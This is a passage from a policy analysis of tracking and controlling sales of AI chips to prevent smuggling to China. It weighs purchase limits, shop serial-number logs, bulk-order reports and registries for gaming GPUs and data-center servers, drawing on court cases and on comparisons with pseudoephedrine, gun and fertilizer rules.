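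In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association raised a different objection, that tracking might not work at all. On November 12, MIT Technology Review published an interview in which Rep. Foster described Nvidia's private reaction to technical safeguards as "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026), which summarizes and links to the original article.

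This account is one side's memory of private conversations. Both positions could be sincere, since the trade association speaks for many companies, some of which may find tracking harder than Nvidia does.

However, Nvidia's own products support Foster's account. In December 2025, the company announced Fleet Intelligence, software that lets customers monitor their chips across different data centers. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), another summary of the magazine's report, says the tool could show which country a chip is in. Nvidia confirmed this to Reuters but would not say whether the tool could prevent smuggling.

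Nvidia went further on November 30, 2026, less than three weeks after the interview appeared. It now requires neoclouds (companies that specialize in renting out AI computing power) outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence to prove where their GPUs are, according to *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* (Stanciuc, 2026). The company is also appointing a compliance chief who will report to its chief executive, Jensen Huang, and its board.

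Requiring customers to use location checks makes it hard to argue that the checks are infeasible. The remaining objections concern how reliable the checks must be and who is liable when they fail. The association could still say that Fleet Intelligence is easier than the bill's toughest option, which would require a GPU to signal its location when it comes online. Software that a customer agrees to run may also fail against a customer who wants to deceive Nvidia.

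The announcement came shortly before Huang was due to appear before Congress, while lawmakers were deciding whether to include the bill in the annual defense act. Nvidia may have hoped to show that a law was unnecessary, much as the medicine makers offered NPLEx to avoid prescription requirements. It may also have wanted to catch more smuggling after the trouble over Megaspeed. A company that runs its own tracking can choose which customers to cover and what to tell the government, and a law would limit those choices.

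### When sellers cooperated

Sellers have been most willing to keep or share records when doing so saved them work, as Access 2000 did for gun makers and wholesalers. A distributor that received a hundred requests a day about GPU serial numbers might want a similar system, but a shop that received one a year would not.

Sellers also cared about whether competitors had to follow the same rule, which helps explain why the Fertilizer Institute preferred a federal register to a mix of state ones. A GPU shop that asked for ID on its own would risk losing customers to shops that didn't, but that risk would mostly disappear if every shop had to ask. The rule would also have to cover online sellers, or they would gain the business that physical shops lost.

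Cooperation is less risky for retailers when they have legal protection, such as the immunity pharmacies have when they share records in good faith. Without it, a customer could sue a GPU retailer for sharing too much, and the government could investigate it for withholding records.

Lawsuits against narrow rules have worked poorly for sellers, as gun dealers found when they challenged the reporting of multiple rifle sales. Retailers have had more success by avoiding the regulated product. A log for the fastest gaming cards would therefore be easy for shops to avoid, despite its low cost. Pharmacies had customers who kept asking for pseudoephedrine, but a computer shop can sell almost all of its customers a card that needs no form.

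## Testing the designs on GPUs

How well a purchase log works depends heavily on the product. The table compares GPUs with the older products on five properties. The ratings are rough. For GPUs, a "harmful quantity" means enough cards or servers to match 1,000 H100s.

| Product | Lasts and has a serial number? | Harmful quantity compared with a normal purchase | Can the seller spot a bad buyer? | Share sold through shops | Resale |
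|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pseudoephedrine | No | A few boxes | Rarely | Nearly all | Easy |
| Guns | Yes | One is enough | Sometimes | Nearly all new guns | Easy, often with no record |
| Explosives precursors | No | Often small | Sometimes | Small, since industry buys most | Possible |
| Pill presses | Usually | One is enough | Sometimes | Some, mostly online | Easy, but the seller must report it |
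| Ammonium nitrate | No | Less than many farms buy | Rarely, if the buyer has a farm | Most, through farm suppliers | Possible |
| RTX 5090 | Yes | Thousands of times larger | Rarely | Nearly all | Very easy |
| Data-center servers | Yes | One large order | Sometimes | Almost none | Through brokers |

An RTX 5090 is most like a gun, because it lasts for years, has a serial number and changes hands easily. The main difference is that a single card adds almost nothing to a country's computing power, whereas a single gun can kill someone. A smuggler therefore needs thousands of cards, and could be obstructed by a purchase limit that no gamer would notice.

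Data-center servers are more like fertilizer, because a dangerous amount of either looks like an ordinary business order, and a buyer with a plausible company attracts little attention.

### How many gaming cards match 1,000 H100s

*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) lists 16 H100s as performing 15,840 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, or 990 trillion each. HMC Tech's *NVIDIA GeForce RTX 5090 Full Specs* lists 209.5 trillion for the RTX 5090, a gaming card. By this measure, one H100 equals 4.73 RTX 5090s, so matching 1,000 H100s takes about 4,700 of the gaming cards.

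Other published figures give smaller fleets:

| Basis of comparison | H100 | RTX 5090 | Cards to match 1,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit numbers, 32-bit totals | 990 trillion/s | 209.5 trillion/s | 4,726 |
| 8-bit numbers, 32-bit totals | 1,980 trillion/s | 419 trillion/s | 4,726 |
| 8-bit numbers, 16-bit totals on the gaming card | 1,980 trillion/s | 838 trillion/s | 2,363 |
| Speed of reading memory | 3.35 TB/s | 1.79 TB/s | 1,872 |

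The "totals" matter because a GPU spends most of its time multiplying pairs of numbers and adding up the results. If it keeps the running total in only 16 bits, rounding errors build up, so developers usually train models with 32-bit totals. The RTX 5090 runs at half speed in that mode. The US export threshold doesn't account for this difference, so the card counts as 42% of an H100 instead of 21%. Memory speed matters more for running a finished chatbot, because the GPU often has to wait for data.

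Memory size makes the comparison rougher. An RTX 5090 has 32 GB and an H100 has 80 GB. Training a model with 70 billion parameters takes roughly 16 bytes of memory per parameter, or 1,120 GB, before counting intermediate results. Holding that much would take 14 H100s or 35 RTX 5090s.

Those 35 cards would also have to exchange data constantly. H100s in the same server do this at up to 900 GB per second through dedicated links. The RTX 5090 has no such links and uses the PC's expansion slot, which is about seven times slower. A fleet training a large model would therefore need more than 4,700 cards. The gap is even wider for newer data-center GPUs. Slides from NVIDIA (2025) describe GPUs with 288 GB of memory and links of 1,800 GB per second, installed in racks where 72 GPUs work as one.

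The gaming fleet might not be much cheaper either. At October's price of about $7,000, 4,700 cards would cost $33 million. For comparison, prosecutors accuse Greg Lui, the owner of a California computer reseller, of smuggling servers to China. *Feds Arrest Solution Provider Owner In Alleged $300M GPU Server Smuggling Scheme* (Kovar, 2026) reports that he allegedly ordered 27 of them for about $7.6 million in one transaction. If each held eight GPUs, the usual number, 125 servers at that price of $281,000 each would provide 1,000 GPUs for $35 million. The gaming cards would also use about 2.7 megawatts at full power, nearly four times as much as 1,000 H100s, and someone would have to install them in well over a thousand PCs.

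However, card prices change quickly. In June 2026, TweakTown's *MSI denies involvement after a shipment of its GeForce RTX 5090 GPUs* listed an RTX 5090 for about $4,000. At that price, the fleet would have cost $19 million.

### Quantity limit with a real-time block

The number of cards a group can collect under a purchase limit is:

**quantity = buyers × limit × periods**

The table shows how many buyers a smuggler would need in order to collect 4,700 cards in a year. The last column is based on an assumed 1 in 1,000 chance that each buyer tells the police, independently of the others.

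| Limit per person | Cards per buyer | Buyers needed | Chance that at least one tells the police |
|---|---|---|---|
| One per shop every 30 days, if each buyer visits ten shops | 120 | 40 | 4% |
| One every 30 days across all shops | 12 | 392 | 32% |
| Two a year across all shops | 2 | 2,350 | 90% |
| One a year across all shops | 1 | 4,700 | 99% |

Combining records across shops makes the 30-day limit ten times stricter in this example, and extending the period to a year makes it another twelve times stricter. A limit like Micro Center's in 2021 would barely slow an organized group that could also buy from other chains.

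Paying buyers $200 a card would cost the smuggler $940,000 in total, adding only 3% to the price of the fleet. The main difficulty would be finding thousands of people who could all keep quiet. Pseudoephedrine limits never created this problem, because a few people could legally buy enough for a small lab.

The limit would do less against small smugglers. Someone who wants 20 cards to sell to a dealer in Shenzhen needs only 20 friends, even under the strictest rule in the table. If 235 people did the same, together they would move as many cards as the large group, and each would be much less likely than that group to attract an informer.

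Businesses are a bigger weakness because the law would have to give them a larger allowance. An animation studio with 40 artists can't manage with one card a year. If each company could buy 100, a smuggler would need only 47 companies. The government could require a license for orders that large, as some EU countries do for strong chemicals, but officials would then have to distinguish real studios from front companies.

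A US limit also would not apply to shops abroad. TweakTown's *Sanctioned GeForce RTX 5090 makes its way to a Chinese auction site* describes people in China flying to nearby countries to buy the card for resale. A US database would not include those purchases.

### Serial numbers held by shops

Suppose there is no limit, but every shop records each card's serial number and the buyer's ID. If customs officers in Malaysia seized 50 of the 4,700 cards and traces succeeded 76% of the time, as gun traces did in 2024, officials would get 38 names.

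If 40 people had bought equal shares of the fleet, the 38 traces would identify about 25 of them, several more than once, and the repeated names would be a strong lead. If 4,700 people had bought one card each, the traces would produce 38 names with no obvious connection. A strict limit would therefore make the shops' records less revealing, although police could still question the 38 buyers about who had paid them.

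Card makers can already do part of this work. After pictures appeared that seemed to show hundreds of new RTX 5090s on pallets in China, MSI said it had never sold the card there. The company said its global serial-number tracking showed that such cards came mainly from "overseas retail markets", and that unauthorized dealers had imported them.

MSI did not name the countries, say how many cards it had checked, or explain whether people had bought them one at a time or a shop had sold them by the pallet. The picture suggests bulk purchases, since the visible cards were all from two MSI product lines. MSI has a reason to blame retailers, because the alternative is that its own distributors diverted the cards. A log kept by the shop could help settle the question by showing who bought each card.

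MSI runs a public website for checking serial numbers, *Official Product Serial Number Validation*, and forbids automated and bulk searches on it. A tracing service for officials could have the same restriction, so that an officer could look up a seized card but not download a list of customers.

Serial-number stickers are a weak basis for tracing a product because they can be moved. In March 2026, the U.S. Department of Justice announced charges against three men in a case involving the server maker Supermicro. Gizmodo reports that surveillance cameras had recorded someone using a hair dryer to move labels and serial-number stickers between server boxes and dummy servers. An inspector who checked only the stickers could have concluded that the real servers were still there.

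Gaming cards present a similar problem. Gamers Nexus' *The NVIDIA AI GPU Black Market* (2025) describes a buyer in the United States who removed the GPU chips from video cards and shipped them to Chinese companies. Once a chip is on another board, the number on the original box no longer helps trace it. To trace such a chip, card makers would have to keep a list that matches each box to an identifier inside the chip.

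Tracing also can't stop the first shipment. It could help officials shut down a smuggling group after they find some of its cards, but by then months may have passed and most of the cards may already be in China.

### Reports of bulk orders

A third design would have sellers report anyone who buys ten or more controlled cards in a year. Nobody publishes the number of such buyers, so this example uses invented figures:

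| Buyers of ten or more cards | Number |
|---|---|
| Small firms | 1,100 |
| Film, animation and game studios | 500 |
| Schools and university labs | 380 |
| Smugglers | 20 |
| **Total** | **2,000** |

The 20 smugglers buy an average of 235 cards each, which adds up to the fleet of 4,700. The alert flags all of them, but 1,980 of the 2,000 buyers it flags (99%) are innocent. Even with 200 smugglers, 91% of flagged buyers would be innocent.

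Officials could reduce false alarms by checking whether each buyer has a real business and a place to use the cards. Suppose 5% of the innocent buyers and 80% of the smugglers fail this check. That leaves 99 innocent buyers and 16 smugglers, so 86% of the remaining suspects are innocent.

They could instead raise the threshold to 100 cards. If 60 innocent buyers and ten smugglers bought that many, 86% of the flagged buyers would again be innocent, but half of the smugglers would be missed. The check on the business is better in this example because it catches more smugglers.

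A high share of false alarms is tolerable if an alert leads only to a few questions. At an hour each, 2,000 reports would take one full-time employee about a year. The same share would be unacceptable if every alert led to a police search or a refused sale, since a school would lose its computer lab if its purchase records resembled a smuggler's.

Smugglers could respond by buying nine cards from each shop. Staff would then have to notice something besides the quantity. One warning sign they might look for, listed in BIS's guidance, is that the buyer is a company founded shortly after the export controls began. This was true of ALX Solutions, a California company whose operators prosecutors accuse of exporting GPUs to China, according to the U.S. Department of Justice.

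Other signs were visible mainly to banks. Lui's company, EarthMade, already looked like a normal reseller and advertised servers on its website. But prosecutors say it received more than $176 million from two Malaysian shipping companies in less than ten months. A manufacturer taking EarthMade's orders might never have learned where the money came from.

A tip exposed part of another network. Fox (2025) describes the case in *Criminal Complaint*, a Commerce Department agent's sworn account. Investigators learned in May 2025 that pallets of Nvidia GPUs bound for China were in a New Jersey warehouse. Two days later, they saw people replacing the Nvidia labels with ones for "SANDKYAN", a company they believe is fake. The export paperwork described the GPUs as items such as "adapters". The warehouse's usual orders listed only the number, weight and size of the pallets, so its records alone would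 not have revealed what was inside. A reporting law should therefore cover warehouse and freight companies too, because their workers may see things the seller can't.

### A full registry

A full registry, in which owners report every sale or move, suits data-center servers because companies already keep inventories of expensive equipment and rarely move it.

Fox alleges that one Houston company bought at least $60 million of H100 and H200 GPUs between October 2024 and May 2025. At about $34,000 each, that is roughly 1,800 GPUs. A registry would have required the company to say where it had installed them. If it had given an address without enough electricity or cooling, officials would have had a reason to investigate before it bought more.

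The registry would have to keep tracking chips after they leave the United States. Fortune (2025) reports the arrest of four men accused of sending Nvidia chips from Alabama to China through Malaysia and Thailand. A registry that stopped at the first export would have recorded a buyer in an allowed country but not the next shipment. Inspectors would also need to switch on some machines and verify the chips inside, because dummy servers with genuine stickers could otherwise fool them.

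Gaming cards are much harder to keep on such a list. Suppose Americans buy 240,000 controlled cards in a year, smugglers take 4,700 of them, and officials later ask the registered owners of 240 randomly chosen cards to show they still have them. About five of those cards would have been smuggled. But if one in ten honest owners had sold, given away or thrown out a card without reporting it, another 24 would be missing for innocent reasons.

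So even a registry that recorded every first sale correctly would soon contain many wrong entries. Officials could penalize people like Marta Lind for failing to report a used sale, but they would spend most of their time on gamers. A shop-held record avoids this problem because it lists only the first buyer.

### The dispute over consumer GPUs

Researchers disagree about how far controls on AI chips should extend. In *Part III* of a study of "flexible hardware-enabled guarantees", Aarne and Petrie (2025) propose attaching a secure processor to each AI chip to provide proof of how the owner has used the chip. They would register data-center chips and inspect a random selection. They think governments could probably exempt consumer GPUs.

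They mainly argue that a government or large company would have trouble using gaming cards on a large scale without inspectors or intelligence agencies noticing. They also doubt that enough cards exist for a very large stockpile. That depends on the size of the fleet. Matching 100,000 H100s would take about 470,000 RTX 5090s, or twice the assumed yearly US sales of controlled cards. A buyer could hardly hide a purchase that large, but matching 1,000 H100s would take only 2% of those sales and might not stand out.

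Aarne and Petrie accept that malicious users could still get small amounts of computing power from gaming cards. They argue that restricting new cards would do little to prevent this because governments could not realistically recall the ones people already own. That is a strong objection to adding hardware controls to gaming cards, but a weaker one to keeping sales records, which can help investigate new diversion even if they don't cover older cards.

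The exemption they propose also depends on governments making reasonable efforts to stop anyone from stockpiling the cards and to limit their usefulness in large clusters. If necessary, officials could ask distributors for documents showing that a random sample of cards went to ordinary consumers.

If smugglers had taken 2% of the cards, a random sample of 100 would have an 87% chance of including at least one of theirs. The documents would expose a distributor that had sold pallets to an exporter, but a card bought by a straw purchaser would look normal. These checks would also need records of the sales. Shops could log gaming cards even if a registry exempted them, and those logs would make Aarne and Petrie's spot checks work better.

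Rahman is more enthusiastic about registries. Training a model across many sites is less efficient than training it in one data center, so it takes more hardware. A registry that covers a large share of the world's chips would make that extra hardware hard to acquire unnoticed. Rahman rates a registry combined with location checks as highly effective against private groups and moderately effective against states, with a low burden on everyone else.

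Rahman warns that chips already in use would weaken a new registry. Many lack the features needed for location checks, and developers can combine older chips with newer ones. The problem would last until the older chips were no longer useful. Rahman therefore recommends using a registry alongside inspections, rewards for informers and ordinary intelligence work.

Rahman's argument is about tracking AI chips in general and does not specifically call for registering gaming cards, so the two positions are closer than they first appear. Both support registering data-center chips and recognize that older chips are a problem. Aarne and Petrie expect a census to find most existing data-center chips fairly easily, because a small number of companies own the vast majority. RTX 4090s in people's homes would be harder to find because their ownership is not concentrated in this way.

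The remaining disagreement depends on how well scattered gaming cards can train advanced models. If such training became practical, the case for including gaming cards would be stronger, but so would the need to find the millions of powerful cards that shops have already sold without recording the buyer. A registry of new sales would do little about those cards for years.

### How much diversion goes through shops

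The largest US court cases involve companies that bought servers or data-center GPUs in bulk:

| Case | Alleged amount | Where the goods came from |
|---|---|---|
| Supermicro | About $2.5 billion of servers | The manufacturer |
| EarthMade | More than $300 million of servers | Bulk orders by a reseller |
| Houston company | At least $60 million of GPUs | A large US technology company |

In the Supermicro case, a Southeast Asian company allegedly bought the servers and used false documents to pose as their final user. Fortune (2026) reports that a logistics company then put them in unmarked boxes for shipment to China. According to Gizmodo, at least $510 million worth of servers went to China in a few weeks in spring 2025. That is about 15 times the price of the 125 servers in the fleet calculation.

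Not all of the allegations have been proven. One of the three defendants, Ting-Wei Sun, has pleaded guilty, while Supermicro's co-founder Wally Liaw denies the charges (Constantin, 2026, *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*). The U.S. Department of Justice (2026) has announced Lui's arrest but no conviction.

The cases still show that smugglers can get the most computing power for the least effort by ordering servers in bulk. Lui would have needed about five orders of 27 servers to get 1,000 GPUs. Someone buying RTX 5090s one at a time would have to make 4,700 purchases to get the same computing power. CRN's *US Indicts Three In Second Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Case* describes a similar alleged scheme, in which three people sought servers from a California hardware company and planned to send them to China through Thailand.

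Connor (2026), in *RTX 5090 and RTX 4090 GPUs named in alleged $300 million NVIDIA smuggling scheme*, links both consumer cards to the court case against Lui. But Kovar dates the alleged server purchases to 2023 and 2024, before the RTX 5090 went on sale, so that card can't explain the $300 million. Even if Lui's company dealt in gaming cards, a limit on walk-in customers might not have affected it, because it was a reseller that could order from suppliers.

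Like Epoch AI's data, court cases probably undercount small sales. Gamers Nexus found people whom prosecutors could easily miss, including a smuggler who drove a Prius around the western United States with equipment for testing GPUs. The equipment suggests that he bought used cards, which a log of new sales would not record.

For gaming cards alone, retail may be the main source, as MSI claims. Demand for smuggled cards could also have grown since May 2026, when China banned imports of the RTX 5090 D v2, a slower version Nvidia made for the Chinese market. Peddie reports in *Second best not good enough, says China* that the ban surprised Nvidia.

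But smugglers would have had to move between about 156,000 and 312,000 RTX 5090s, depending on which throughput figure applies, for gaming cards to make up a tenth of Epoch AI's median estimate of smuggled computing power. That is comparable to the assumed annual US sales of all controlled cards. Retail's share of the smuggled computing power is therefore probably small, though nobody has measured it.

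### Combining the designs

The most defensible system would treat data-center chips and gaming cards differently. A registry would track data-center chips, including those abroad, and inspectors would check the chips themselves as well as their stickers. Shops selling controlled gaming cards would record the serial number and the buyer's ID, keep the records themselves and answer requests about individual cards. They would also question bulk buyers and report those whose answers did not make sense.

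This combination would leave out a legal limit on purchases for now. A yearly limit performs well against a group that needs 4,700 cards from American shops, but it requires a pooled database of ordinary buyers, and the known cases give little sign that such groups exist. If traces later showed that smugglers were hiring hundreds of people to buy cards, the case for a limit would be much stronger. Each shop could still set its own limit.

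The registry would cost more to run per chip than a shop log, because officials would have to visit data centers. But it would cover the products that account for most of the known smuggling. The shop log would cost only about $5 a card and would provide better evidence about whether retail diversion is a serious problem.

Several gaps would remain. Shops have already sold many RTX 4090s and 5090s, and if Nvidia has stopped making the 5090, a new log might record very few sales until a successor appears. Smugglers could still buy used cards or shop in other countries. China could keep American officials from examining the cards that arrived there, so officials could not start many traces. If a seller's managers were helping the smugglers, as prosecutors allege in the Supermicro case, officials could not trust the seller's reports about its customers.
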